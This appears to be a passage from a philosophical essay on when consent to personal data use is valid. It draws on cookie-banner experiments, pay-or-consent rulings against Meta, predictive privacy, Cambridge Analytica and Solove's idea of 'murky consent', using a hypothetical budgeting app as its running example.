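A test designed for coercion also seems unlikely to work for manipulation. A threat removes a person's acceptable alternatives, so it makes sense to ask whether any are left. But someone who waits until a person is tired and miserable leaves all her alternatives in place and gets her to choose when she is worse at choosing between them. If a lender waited for a customer to get drunk before producing the contract, few people would think it enough that the customer could have refused to sign. Mandava and Millum could say that a very drunk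 customer isn't competent to consent, which is a separate condition. But a mildly drunk customer is competent, and the lender's behaviour still seems to count against the contract.

The philosopher David Owens holds that an influence invalidates consent when it wrongs the person who consents. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf similarly thought that people can disqualify themselves from receiving consent by how they obtain it. On views like these, whether consent is valid depends on what the person asking for it owes the person giving it. A doctor owes patients help in deciding well, so Dr Khan's patients may not have validly consented.

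These views also explain why consent can be valid even when someone could not resist an influence or did not notice it. An offer of ten times what your car is worth may be nearly irresistible, but if you accept it, you have still validly sold the car. A doctor might quietly steer a conversation so that a frightened patient finally looks at her test results. If she then makes a decision based on them, her consent seems sound, even though she never noticed the steering.

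Owens's view, as stated, invalidates too much consent. A rude shop assistant wrongs a customer, but the sale is still valid. Presumably a wrong invalidates consent only if it helps explain why the person agreed. With that change, Owens's view explains relationships of trust better than Mandava and Millum's does, though theirs suits the flower and the passer-by. The budgeting company is more like the doctor than the passer-by, and it uses people's worst moments to get their agreement.

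### Influence that nobody can avoid

Every request for consent has to be framed somehow, and the framing affects the answer. Patients are more likely to agree to an operation with a "90% survival rate" than to one with a "10% mortality rate". The philosopher Jason Hanna argued that such framing effects undermine consent. If a patient agrees under one accurate description but would have refused under another, she seems both to have waived her right and to have kept it.

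*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* replies that people often decide on trivial grounds. A customer who orders the salad because the waiter mentioned it has still chosen the salad, even if he would have ordered the steak had the waiter mentioned that instead. If consent were invalid whenever it depended on something that shouldn't matter, others could overrule competent adults simply for being irrational. The paper adds that framing doesn't deceive anyone, because the two descriptions are logically equivalent, and that there may be no neutral wording, since even a doctor who gives both figures has to give one of them first.

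This seems right about survival rates, but it doesn't justify everything a company might do with a screen. "We support you through difficult times" is not logically equivalent to "we show you loans when you feel low", because the first statement leaves out the facts that would make people refuse. A company also has to put one button first, but it doesn't have to put the other on a different page.

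### How layout changes the answer

Most of the evidence about the design of consent requests comes from cookie notices, which ask website visitors to allow small files that can track what they do online. From November 2018 to March 2019, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the notices that 82,890 people saw on a German shopping website. One experiment used notices that listed types of cookie, or the companies behind them, beside boxes that visitors could tick. About 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% of visitors when the boxes were empty.

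Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie consent notices, gave the researchers its records from 2,000 websites. In those records, 98.8% of visitors accepted all cookies when the boxes were ticked in advance, compared with 5.6% when they were not.

In a smaller experiment, Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested how the placement of the refusal button affects consent. The 40 participants, all in the United States and mostly young and university-educated, installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they normally visited. Removing "reject all" from the first page of the pop-up raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants could still refuse on the second page, but in 93% of interactions they never went beyond the first.

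In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) ran a larger version of this experiment with 563 American adults. Their browser extension passed participants' choices on to the websites where it could, so the choices had real consequences. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. When all the options were on the first screen and none was emphasised, they accepted all cookies on 65% of the assigned sites and 61% of the others. The table compares the main results of the three studies.

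| Study | Change to the notice | Change in acceptance of all cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Utz and colleagues | Boxes ticked in advance instead of empty | From under 0.1% to about 30% on phones and 10% on computers |
| Utz and colleagues | Highlighting "accept" when it is the only button | From 39% to 51% on phones, and from 21% to 27% on computers |
| Nouwens and colleagues | "Reject all" moved off the first page | Up 22 to 23 points |
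| Nouwens and colleagues | Purposes, companies or both listed on the first page | Down 9 to 20 points |
| Farronato and colleagues | "Reject all" moved off the first page | Up 8 points on assigned sites and 5 in ordinary browsing |
| Farronato and colleagues | "Accept all" moved off the first page | Down 46 points on assigned sites and 43 in ordinary browsing |
| Farronato and colleagues | "Accept all" placed first, with or without a brighter colour | Up by less than 4 points |

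Farronato and colleagues found that hiding the "reject all" option had a much smaller effect on acceptance than Nouwens and colleagues did, and the Farronato sample makes that estimate more reliable. But acceptance rates understate the effect. Hiding the option cut refusals by 18 percentage points on the assigned sites and 9 in ordinary browsing, and some of the people who no longer refused closed the banner instead. On most American websites, closing the banner means accepting cookies, but 52% of participants believed it meant rejecting them.

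Colours and ordering affected people's choices much less than hiding an option did, but they are still common. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86% of those that offered a "reject" option used visual nudging towards acceptance. Going by Farronato and colleagues' estimates, such designs probably change few answers, and regulators should worry more about refusals that take extra clicks.

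Few visitors ticked Utz's empty boxes, but accepting everything on those notices took several clicks, and many visitors accepted when one click was enough. Farronato and colleagues' participants also accepted far less often when accepting took extra effort. Many people apparently have only a weak preference and do whatever is easiest. An acceptance rate, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether users welcome tracking or object to it.

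The layout of a consent request affects how much a company can infer from a record of consent. In the week of ordinary browsing, hiding the refusal option raised acceptance from 61% to about 66%, so at least one in twelve of those acceptances depended on the layout, and the company can't tell which ones. When boxes were ticked in advance, nearly all acceptances depended on the layout, and a person who leaves a ticked box alone may not have done anything that counts as giving permission.

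Someone who clicks "accept" because it is the nearest of several visible buttons may still consent, much as the diner chose his salad. Hiding the option to refuse is more serious because it can mislead people about whether they may refuse. Some of Nouwens's participants felt the pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the second page. In Utz's follow-up survey, 28 of the 94 people who answered the question expected that declining would shut them out of the website. If a company's layout creates that belief, the company has deceived people about their options, and even Mandava and Millum would say their consent is invalid.

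Utz and colleagues did not ask visitors for consent before recording their clicks, because they expected most people to ignore the request, which would have spoiled the results. They added a paragraph to the website's privacy policy and told visitors about the study after 30 seconds, but most visitors left in less than ten. The study posed very little risk, but it shows how hard it is to get meaningful consent from people who came to a page for something else.

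### Refusing at a price

A company can show both options clearly and still pressure people by charging those who refuse. Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be "freely given", and Article 7 requires that people be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. In judging whether consent is free, regulators and courts must also take the utmost account of whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. The regulation's preamble says that consent isn't free if people can't refuse without detriment, but it is hard to decide whether a fee is a detriment or just the price of the service.

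*Paying for Privacy* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, a "pay-or-tracking wall", in which visitors must pay, agree to tracking or leave. An older "tracking wall" lets them only agree or leave. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced a pay-or-tracking wall in Europe in November 2023, after the EU's top court ruled that it needed consent to target advertisements using personal data. Avoiding those advertisements cost at least €10 a month, according to Fortune (2024).

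Companies have a reasonable case that this is a real choice. Running a social network costs money, and nobody has a right to use one for free. Newspapers charge readers, and a reader who can't afford one hasn't been coerced. If people can freely accept a free service funded by advertising, it seems odd that adding the option to pay should make their acceptance less free. The court had said that platforms should offer an equivalent alternative to people who refuse consent, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

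Whether this case succeeds depends on the user's starting point. Mandava and Millum hold that an offer respects a person's autonomy because it makes her better off if she accepts, whereas a threat makes her worse off if she doesn't. Someone who starts with no access to Facebook gains from being able to get it for either money or data. But we would not call it an offer if a landlord charged a tenant €10 a month to stop reading her post. Similarly, if the user already has a right that Meta not combine her data without permission, the fee looks more like a charge for respecting that right.

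The landlord comparison is unfair to a company that is only trying to cover its costs. One way to tell whether the comparison applies is to ask if the company could fund the service less intrusively, such as by showing advertisements that match the page rather than the person. *I will never pay for this* (2025), which examines how users see these arrangements, recommends adding such an option and a "reject all" button. If a company could cover its costs that way but refuses to, it can't say that it needs either the user's money or her profile. If it couldn't cover them that way, a moderate fee seems fair.

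How easily a person can leave a service also matters. A reader who dislikes one news site's terms can usually find the news elsewhere, but Facebook is harder to replace for someone whose friends, clubs and customers are all on it. She may also have joined when it charged no fee.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adopted an opinion on "consent or pay" in April 2024. It concluded that large platforms would in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offered users only a choice between accepting behavioural advertising and paying a fee. It didn't rule out fees, but urged platforms to consider also offering a free option that uses little or no personal data for advertising.

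The European Commission reached a similar result under the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest platforms. On 23 April 2025 it decided that Meta's model, which made users choose between consenting and paying, had not let them freely consent to the combination of their personal data. It fined the company €200 million, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) explains that the decision covered only March to November 2024, when users faced that choice. In November 2024 Meta added a free option with less personalised advertisements.

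The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) objected that Meta showed this new option only later in the process, described it in unclear and non-neutral language, and gave users the impression they could ignore the later steps. These complaints closely resemble the findings about cookie notices, since adding a free alternative does little good if people stop before they reach it.

Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, noted the Commission's stated willingness to ignore the "economic pain" that enforcement causes large platforms. This is a fair concern about the policy, since a platform that earns less may offer its users less. But a platform's financial need for its users' consent doesn't make that consent voluntary.

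In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged Meta's undertaking to give users an "effective choice", from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission did not find that the new version complied with the law. Meta introduced it in January, and in March BEUC published a critical analysis of the screens where users make the choice.

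Suppose the budgeting company offered a version without loan offers for £4 a month. If that is about what it earns in fees from an average user, the price is not a penalty for refusing. But the people who most need help with a budget are often those who can least afford £4, and they may also be the most likely to borrow when they feel low. The company would be asking its poorest users to accept a risk that richer users could pay to avoid. That is a reason to offer them a free way to refuse, especially if the company could fund the app by advertising things other than loans. Their poverty doesn't by itself make their consent invalid, though, since poor people can make binding agreements like anyone else.

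### Agreeing because refusing seems pointless

Even when refusing is free and the button to refuse is easy to find, a user may agree because she no longer believes her answer matters. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term "digital resignation" for cases where people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that companies cultivate this feeling, for example with vague reassurances and confusing language. They see resignation as a fairly rational response to how companies behave, not as a sign that people don't care.

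Some participants in Nouwens's cookie experiment accepted because they didn't believe the controls were meaningful, and others just wanted to reach the site. In Utz's survey, 12 of 94 people expected a website to behave the same way whether they accepted or declined cookies. One said that refusing cookies didn't mean a site would collect any less data. *Nobody should control the end user* (2025) cites research that links repeated requests to fatigue and automatic acceptance. Farronato and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in people's choices when pop-ups could appear every ten minutes rather than every hour. Fatigue may build up over years, which their one-week experiment wouldn't detect.

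People who click "accept" without thinking may be resigned, tired or indifferent, and a company can't tell which from its records. Someone who doesn't mind tracking can validly agree to it in half a second. But a resigned person thinks the company is telling her what will happen rather than asking, so her click is closer to submission than to authorisation.

Whether her resignation invalidates her consent depends partly on whether she is right that refusing is useless. If a company would collect her data whatever she clicked, she never had a choice, and there was nothing for her to consent to. If it would respect a refusal but has encouraged her to think otherwise, it has misled her about a fact that matters. The hardest case is an honest company whose users have come to believe that refusing is useless because of how other companies behave. It hasn't wronged them, but if it knows that many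 of them believe this, it has a reason to tell them plainly what happens when they refuse.

A single answer that applied to every website would reduce the fatigue. Farronato and colleagues estimated that a browser-wide setting would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best-designed notices on every site, mainly because it would save time. 62% of their participants preferred this approach. It would suit people with settled views about tracking. But the design of that one request would matter a great deal, and the budgeting company could not learn from a general answer about cookies whether someone wants loan offers when she feels low.

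### Preferences that the service has shaped

A user who dislikes personalised offers but is resigned to them may come to like them over several years, and then agree to them willingly. In a 2026 essay for the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks when a preference formed under unjust social pressure can support effective consent.

Suppose your family punished you whenever you sought anything for yourself, so now you always want others to have what they want, and you give a guest an ornament for that reason. You endorse your generosity, and generosity is admirable, but Pettigrew thinks the guest does some wrong in taking the ornament. He also thinks a patient's consent is less than fully effective if she agrees to risky surgery because everything around her has taught her that only productive lives have value.

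In Pettigrew's third case, Holt never wanted children but agrees to have one because of stigma, material penalties and pressure from a partner. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Imaginative play that once looked dull and repetitive now seems like a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, even though the preference behind it would never have formed without injustice.

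He explains the difference by how each preference came about. The family's punishments left you little room to decide what to care about. The patient had room to decide but lacked other ways of thinking. Holt was unjustly pushed into parenthood but then paid close attention to it and made up their own mind. Effective consent therefore depends on whether the process that produced a preference left the person the freedom and resources to form it for herself.

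Pettigrew doesn't discuss digital services, and his account may not apply to all of them. He is concerned with strong pressure that arises from injustice, and a useful app with a few annoying defaults hardly exerts that kind of pressure. Where a service does, his test gives different results for people who want the same thing. One user of the budgeting app may have tried its suggestions, noticed which ones helped and come to value them. Another may have stopped minding the loan offers because minding was unpleasant and changed nothing. A third may like them because she has spent two years seeing messages in the app that say confident people borrow. Only the first clearly formed her preference in a way that resembles Holt's.

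Even she differs from Holt, whose child didn't choose which parts of parenthood Holt would notice. A company can choose what its app shows her, so it might show her every bill she paid on time with a loan and never the total interest. She would be attending closely to something the company had arranged for her to like. For attention to have the role Pettigrew gives it, the person must be able to attend to the disadvantages as well.

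Accepting later consent could also reward the company for wronging its users. If it began sending offers without valid consent and users later came to like them, it could ask again and get a sincere "yes" as a result. Hyams's principle that people should not gain from violating someone's rights counts against letting it benefit this way. Yet it would be strange to tell Holt that a second child can't be a free choice because the first was not. Perhaps the later consent can be valid from then on, while the user keeps her complaint about the earlier offers and any claim she has to the fees.

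The company could test such a preference fairly before relying on it. It could turn off the loan offers for two months, show the user what she had borrowed and what it had cost her, and then ask whether she wanted the offers back. If she said yes, she would be choosing after living both with and without them. If the company expected most users to say no, it would have reason to doubt the consent it already had.

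## People affected by other people's consent

Suppose the company asks fairly, and a user understands the loan offers and willingly agrees to them. Her consent is valid, but she can waive only her own claims. Her bank records show when her brother borrows money from her and how often her flatmate is late with the rent. The company can also use her records to learn how people behave when they feel low, and then look for the same behaviour in people who refused the app.

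### Information about more than one person

*Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) examines how one person's disclosures can reveal something about another. An observer may learn about someone from her ties to family and friends, her similarity to people the observer already knows about, or her difference from them. For example, if people with healthy finances let a lender see their accounts in exchange for a lower rate, the lender may start to suspect anyone who refuses.

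Social ties are the most familiar way for one person's consent to expose another person's data. Anyone who uploads an address book to an app gives it the names and numbers of people who may never have heard of it. Any participant in a conversation can hand over all of its messages. Even people who have never joined a social network can lose some privacy through those who have. According to Science News Explores' *Social networks can learn about you through your friends*, David Garcia used data from Friendster, an early social network, and could predict whether people outside the network were married or identified as gay. His predictions improved as more members shared information about themselves.

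Genes are a harder case because people can't share their own genetic information without sharing some of their relatives'. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz imagine Peter, who learns from a DNA test that he is prone to a heart disease and posts the news online. His identical twin, Carl, is furious, because he took a similar test years ago and told nobody, to avoid exposing Peter too. Peter's claimed right to share information about himself conflicts with Carl's claimed right to keep his own information private. Consumer genetics companies seek authorisation from only one person before processing a profile, as the online law journal Jotwell's review of Barocas and Levy's article points out. This doesn't settle conflicts like the one between Peter and Carl.

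Munch and Mainz think Carl may have a valid complaint, but few other people in his position would. Everyone knows that identical twins have the same genes, so Peter could foresee what he was revealing. People usually can't foresee what others will infer from what they say. In another example, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly and takes care not to mention anything medical. The friend happens to have been reading medical journals and works out what is wrong with the brother. It would be unfair to treat Miles as a wrongdoer for a mistake he couldn't reasonably have avoided.

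This seems right, and it means that people who consent to share their own data are rarely to blame for what a company learns about others. Someone who uploads an address book has less of an excuse, since she knows whose numbers are in it. The company has even less, because it knows what it plans to infer. Munch and Mainz accept that those who routinely exploit such connections may have a duty not to exploit them, even if the people who supply the information have no duty to withhold it.

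### Learning from volunteers

A company can also learn about people from data about strangers. The American retailer Target knew from its baby shower registry that some of its customers were pregnant. Its analysts looked for distinctive habits in those customers' purchases and then searched for the same habits in other customers' records. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, pointed out that Target must have identified these habits from a tiny proportion of its customers.

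They called this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people who consent to disclose something force a choice on everyone else. The more representative those few are, the less anyone else gains by refusing. The name is a little unfair to the minority, since the women on the registry wanted presents for their babies, and Target decided to apply what it had learned to other people.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls what those other people lose "predictive privacy". In Mühlhoff (2021), *Predictive privacy*, he wrote that it is violated when someone uses data about many other individuals to predict sensitive information about a person or group, against their will or without their knowledge. The prediction must also lead to decisions that affect someone's well-being or freedom.

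Mühlhoff (2023) gave the example of sexual orientation on Facebook. Even if only a small percentage of users state theirs, that is still several million people, enough to train a model that estimates sexual orientation for everyone else, including people who deliberately left the question blank.

Unlike older threats to privacy, prediction doesn't require stealing someone's data or working out which anonymous record is hers. Mühlhoff notes that the volunteers' data can be anonymous, and that the GDPR doesn't restrict the processing of anonymous data. A company could therefore expose people who never volunteered, even while protecting every volunteer's privacy.

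### What one refusal is worth

Suppose, for example, that 10% of people have a trait such as depression, and that a company studies volunteers who have told it whether they have the trait. Among these volunteers, 60% of those with the trait and 5% of those without it show a certain spending pattern. The table shows what to expect among 1,000 people.

| | Show the pattern | Don't show it | Total |
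|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Don't have the trait | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Now suppose that someone who never volunteered shows the pattern. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she has the trait is:

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045) ≈ 57%

The company's estimate has risen from 10% to 57%, though she has told nobody how she feels. If she had not shown the pattern, it would have fallen to 40 in 895, or about 4.5%, so the company learns something about her either way.

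To improve on 10%, the company still has to observe whether her spending shows the pattern. It also has to assume that she resembles the volunteers. If only 3% of the people who refuse have the trait, and the pattern is just as informative for them, the estimate for someone who shows it is 27%. If 20% of them have the trait, perhaps because people with it are more likely to refuse, the estimate is 75%.

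Keeping her own record out of the study barely helps her. Suppose 1,050 of the company's 10,000 volunteers show the pattern, and 600 of those 1,050 have the trait. If one of the 600 withdraws, the estimate falls from 57.14% to 57.10%. Even if 9,000 volunteers withdrew at random, the remaining 1,000 would usually still give an estimate between 48% and 67%. Hiding her spending would help her much more, but this is difficult because her bank and the shops she uses need some of the same data to serve her.

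Strong privacy protection for volunteers doesn't prevent their data from being used to make inferences about other people. The US Census Bureau has adopted differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect published statistics. Critics complained that they could still use the bureau's figures to predict the ethnicity of voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses, about as accurately as before. In reply, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) explained that the technique was working as intended. It hides individual records but preserves patterns in the population, and anyone can apply those patterns to people who aren't in the data.

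The company will also make many mistakes, since 45 of the 105 people who show the pattern don't have the trait. Mühlhoff calls the step from a population statistic to a decision about one person the "prediction gap" and compares it to placing a bet. He counts inaccurate predictions as violations too. This makes sense if the concern is how companies treat people, because someone who pays more for insurance when the insurer wrongly thinks she is depressed has at least as much to complain about as someone who pays more and is depressed.

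### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used both ways of getting from one person's data to another's. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, collected Facebook data through a personality-quiz app for a project with the company. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app directly, but the app also collected data from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, more than 180 for every user. Facebook put the number at up to 87 million, according to MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds*.

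Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan adapted one of those apps. The data was used to train an algorithm that generated personality scores for the app's users and their friends. The FTC explained that Cambridge Analytica and Kogan matched these scores with US voter records.

Even the people who used the app had not validly consented. The FTC found that they were told the app would not download their name "or any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which can lead to their real names. Accurate disclosure would have solved that problem for the users, but not for their friends. Even if all 270,000 users had understood and agreed to everything, they could have permitted Kogan to use only their own profiles, not those of 50 million other people.

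A friend who had never heard of the quiz was no better informed than a user of the budgeting app who never opened its policy, even if, as Facebook might have argued, the friend had accepted the site's rules about apps by accepting its terms.

There is much less evidence about whether any of this changed votes. The company did try to influence voters. *Microtargeted Political Ads* (King, 2022) reports that in 2014 it aimed advertisements showing war and unrest abroad at "neurotic" people in North Carolina to support a Senate candidate. But the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), found that the company had combined the Facebook data with large amounts of personal data it had bought, and built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools. Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO* reports that the regulator also concluded the company was not significantly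 involved in the 2016 referendum on EU membership.

In Scientific American's *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, the psychologist Sander van der Linden described studies of more than 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to their psychological profiles got 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than other advertisements. He cautioned that shopping differs from voting and that many studies of political persuasion find only small effects. In experiments by Carrella and colleagues, matching political advertisements to personality likewise made them only slightly more persuasive. But van der Linden also pointed out that small effects can matter in close elections such as that of 2016, which Hillary Clinton lost by about 77,000 votes.

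Nobody has shown how many votes Cambridge Analytica changed, if any. An MP noted at a House of Commons hearing that the US Senate Intelligence Committee could not obtain the company's internal communications, which UK authorities had seized. But the friends' complaint doesn't depend on whether any votes changed. Someone who reads your letters to learn how to sway your vote wrongs you even if you vote as you already intended.

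### How other people's sharing lowers the price of privacy

Most people hand over their data for little or nothing, which companies can cite as evidence that people don't value their privacy much. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation, which is that someone has little left to protect if other people's data have already revealed most of what a company wants to know about her.

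In their simplest example, a platform offers to buy data from two users. Full information about either user is worth 1 to the platform. User 1 values her privacy at 0.5, and User 2 values hers at some amount *v*. The users are so alike that data about one reveal almost everything about the other. The platform can then get both users' data very cheaply:

1. User 1 is willing to sell, because her data are worth more to the platform than her privacy is to her.
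2. Her data reveal almost everything about User 2, who now loses almost nothing more by selling her own and will accept a price close to zero.
3. User 2's data in turn reveal almost everything about User 1, so User 1 can't charge much either.

Suppose *v* is 3. User 1 loses privacy worth 0.5 to her and User 2 loses privacy worth 3, for almost no payment. The platform gains 2, so the three together are worse off by 1.5. Each user decided sensibly given what the other was doing, but both would have been better off if neither had sold.

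If *v* is 1 or less, the outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, because the platform gains more than the users lose. But the users still lose, and the platform doesn't have to share its gains with them.

The near-zero price for both users depends on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that, where more than one outcome is stable, the users end up with the one the platform prefers. If each user expected the other to refuse, neither would sell for almost nothing. Without the assumption, the platform might have to pay User 1 the full 0.5, and she would lose nothing, but it could still get User 2's data for almost nothing.

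Few people are as alike as these two users. In a simple version of the model, one user's data remove a share of the platform's uncertainty about the other equal to the square of the correlation between them. If the correlation were 0.5, User 1's data would remove a quarter of the uncertainty about User 2. With *v* at 3, User 2 would then refuse to sell, because the platform wouldn't pay what the rest of her privacy is worth to her. But she would already have lost a quarter of her privacy, worth 0.75 to her, without agreeing to anything or being paid.

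Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem in this model and may make it worse. The losses are greatest when some users care much more about privacy than others, since those who care least will sell information about those who care most. Other people's data can also be useful, and *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) describes how consumers may learn from it which products suit them. Even then, the platform doesn't have to compensate a consumer for what other people's data reveal about her.

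A resigned user who clicks "accept" may therefore be right that refusing would protect very little, even if the company honours every refusal. Her consent can still be valid, but it is poor evidence that she doesn't care about her privacy.

### Drawing conclusions about strangers

These arguments may seem to apply too widely, because we draw conclusions about strangers all the time. A shop assistant doesn't need permission to guess from a customer's shoes what he can afford, and a doctor doesn't need it to conclude that a man who smokes has a higher risk of cancer. Bun and colleagues use the smoking example, and say that calling such an inference a violation of privacy would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

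*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the principle that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything she likes from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In Mainz's example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, about his pickup truck in detail. Tim trains a model on publicly available data and finds that people with such trucks are very likely to vote Republican. He concludes that Jones probably does too, which Jones had wanted to keep to himself. Since every step was legitimate, Mainz doesn't see how the conclusion could violate Jones's rights.

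Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagree, and give the example of Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research. She doesn't know that experts can tell from it that she has a rare disorder, which she wants to keep private. A researcher named Brian works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her right to privacy, because she never intended to reveal the disorder. However, they accept that on their view Sherlock Holmes would infringe the same right merely by deducing her condition from stories she told at a party. Mainz objects that on this view, if Tim knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion, he would have to put his fingers in his ears when Jones talked about his truck.

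Mainz seems right about Holmes and Tim, but this objection does little to justify companies' inferences. People often can't help noticing things, whereas a company has to build a model and can choose not to run it. His principle also covers only legitimately obtained information, and he accepts that companies and governments may have obtained much of theirs illegitimately. He even suggests that someone may have obtained facts by deception if he asked for them in order to infer something that the other person doesn't realise he can infer and wouldn't want him to know. The concealed version of the budgeting app does this when it asks for a user's transactions.

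### When an inference wrongs someone

Mainz's principle also leaves open what people may do with their conclusions. Suppose a doctor on a bus notices a mole on a stranger's neck and suspects skin cancer. She doesn't wrong him by suspecting it, and she might do him a great favour by quietly telling him. But if she told his employer, or used his fright to sell him an expensive cream, he would have a serious complaint, even though her evidence and inference would be the same.

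Mühlhoff similarly makes the effects of a prediction part of his definition, but taken literally, the definition is too broad. It would cover a doctor who uses data about many other people to estimate an unconscious patient's risk of infection. She predicts something sensitive without the patient's knowledge, and the treatment she chooses affects his well-being, but nobody would call this a violation. Mühlhoff's comments on the definition mention "adverse decisions", which would exclude this case.

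Adverse decisions aren't always wrong either. A bank may infer from an applicant's accounts that she couldn't repay a loan, and refuse it. She gave the bank her accounts so that it could judge this. She would have a much stronger complaint if the bank also inferred from the same accounts that she was depressed, and raised the price of her life insurance.

It is harder to say whether an inference can wrong someone if nobody acts on it. Mainz mentions a rival view, that predicting private information is no different from using an X-ray device to see it. This view is most convincing when a company makes the prediction to get round a refusal. Someone who leaves the question about her sexual orientation blank has shown that she doesn't want the platform to have the answer. Unlike a person who makes an inference in passing and forgets it, a platform that estimates the answer anyway and stores the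 result disregards her decision and exposes her to the risk that others will get hold of the estimate.

Suppose the budgeting company sells its model to an online shop. A woman who refused the app buys things there late at night, and the shop uses the model to infer that she feels low and offers her a loan at the checkout. The shop needs a record of her purchases to deliver them and handle returns, but she didn't provide it so that the shop could work out when she felt low and profit from it. The app's users may have willingly helped the company build its model, but they couldn't permit the shop to use it on her. If the shop used the model to withhold its usual loan offers when she seemed low, she would have much less reason to object, though the shop would still be inferring her mood without asking.

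## Duties that remain after consent

The shop that bought the model had no permission from the woman who refused the app, so its duties to her were unchanged. But the company also has duties to users who did agree. Healey's surgeon had his patient's consent to operate and still owed her a duty of care. Privacy law often gives consent more power than that. If a user clicks "accept", the company may do a great deal with her data, and if she doesn't, it needs some other legal ground. Solove thinks the law should recognise something between full consent and none.

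### A weak licence

Solove calls most agreement to data use "murky consent", because it is neither full consent nor a refusal. He would let companies rely on it, but only as a limited licence. They could collect and keep no more than their purpose required, and people could withdraw consent at any time. Companies would also have four duties, and breaking one could invalidate the consent. The last column of the table shows how each duty might apply to the budgeting app.

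| Duty | What it requires | For the budgeting app |
|---|---|---|
| To obtain consent appropriately | No trickery, and more rigorous methods where the risks are higher | A notice might be enough for sorting transactions, but loan offers would need an opt-in and perhaps a pause for thought |
| Not to thwart reasonable expectations | Using data only in ways people could reasonably expect | No inferring moods to sell loans, even if the privacy policy mentions it |
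| Loyalty | Putting the person's interests before the company's own | No offers aimed at moments when users borrow unwisely |
| To avoid unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk of harm to the person or to society | No loan offers to users who are already struggling to repay |

Under these duties, ticking the box in the policy version would permit very little. A company that wanted to use data in ways people didn't expect would need their actual consent, which Solove thinks would be difficult to get, or another legal basis.

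Solove doesn't expect better notices to solve the problem. He cites evidence that people neither read nor understand them, and argues that reforms tend to backfire because people give each request less thought the more often companies ask. Asking less often also has risks. An American law once required people's consent each time a company disclosed which video they had watched. Netflix lobbied Congress to allow a single consent covering two years of viewing. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that someone who agrees once may not think of the particular videos she would rather keep private.

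Solove also suspects that clearer consent makes companies bolder, because a company with a record of clicks may feel entitled to do more than one that has only posted a notice and knows its position is weak. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence that companies with opt-in records treat data worse. His point about the number of requests is stronger. The thirty-word notice about loans could inform a user of one app, but she couldn't give the same attention to a thousand such notices. That is a reason to save explicit requests for risky or surprising uses, as Solove's first duty would encourage.

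Actual consent still matters alongside these duties, even if murky consent counts only when the deal is good for the person. Solove suggests asking what people would agree to if they could give meaningful consent, but the fact that someone would agree to something doesn't mean she has permitted it, as in the example of the friends planning a surprise party. Actual consent therefore has at least two roles. It lets a person turn down a deal that most people would find reasonable, and it lets her choose between reasonable deals. Someone who gives a shop her location for a discount and someone who refuses may both be choosing well.

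Solove wants companies to remain unsure whether the consent they obtain is valid, because the uncertainty would make them careful. This uncertainty might also favour large companies, which can pay lawyers to predict what a regulator will find unreasonable. He accepts that companies will ask for specific rules but thinks regulators can define these duties only case by case.

### Asking properly

In an invited reply, Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, argued that contract law has more to offer than Solove allows. Some American courts no longer assume that a customer who clicks a button has agreed to everything behind it. In *Berkson v. Gogo* (2015), the court set out four questions for deciding whether a customer had accepted a company's online terms, and put the burden of proving what the customer had agreed to on the company. Elvy adapted the questions to privacy policies:

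1. Did the user know that by using the service she would be accepting the company's data practices?
2. Did the design of the site make the policy's provisions easy to find?
3. Did the way she had to show agreement obscure important provisions?
4. Did the company draw her attention to anything that would change what she reasonably took her privacy rights to be?

The policy version of the app passes the first test, since the user ticks a box that mentions the policy. It fails the fourth because the company did nothing to draw her attention to the sentence about moods. Elvy's approach allows a user to accept some provisions and not others, so this user may have agreed to the sorting of her transactions but not to the loan offers. The result is much the same as under Millum and Bromwich's account, but it rests on a test that a court could apply.

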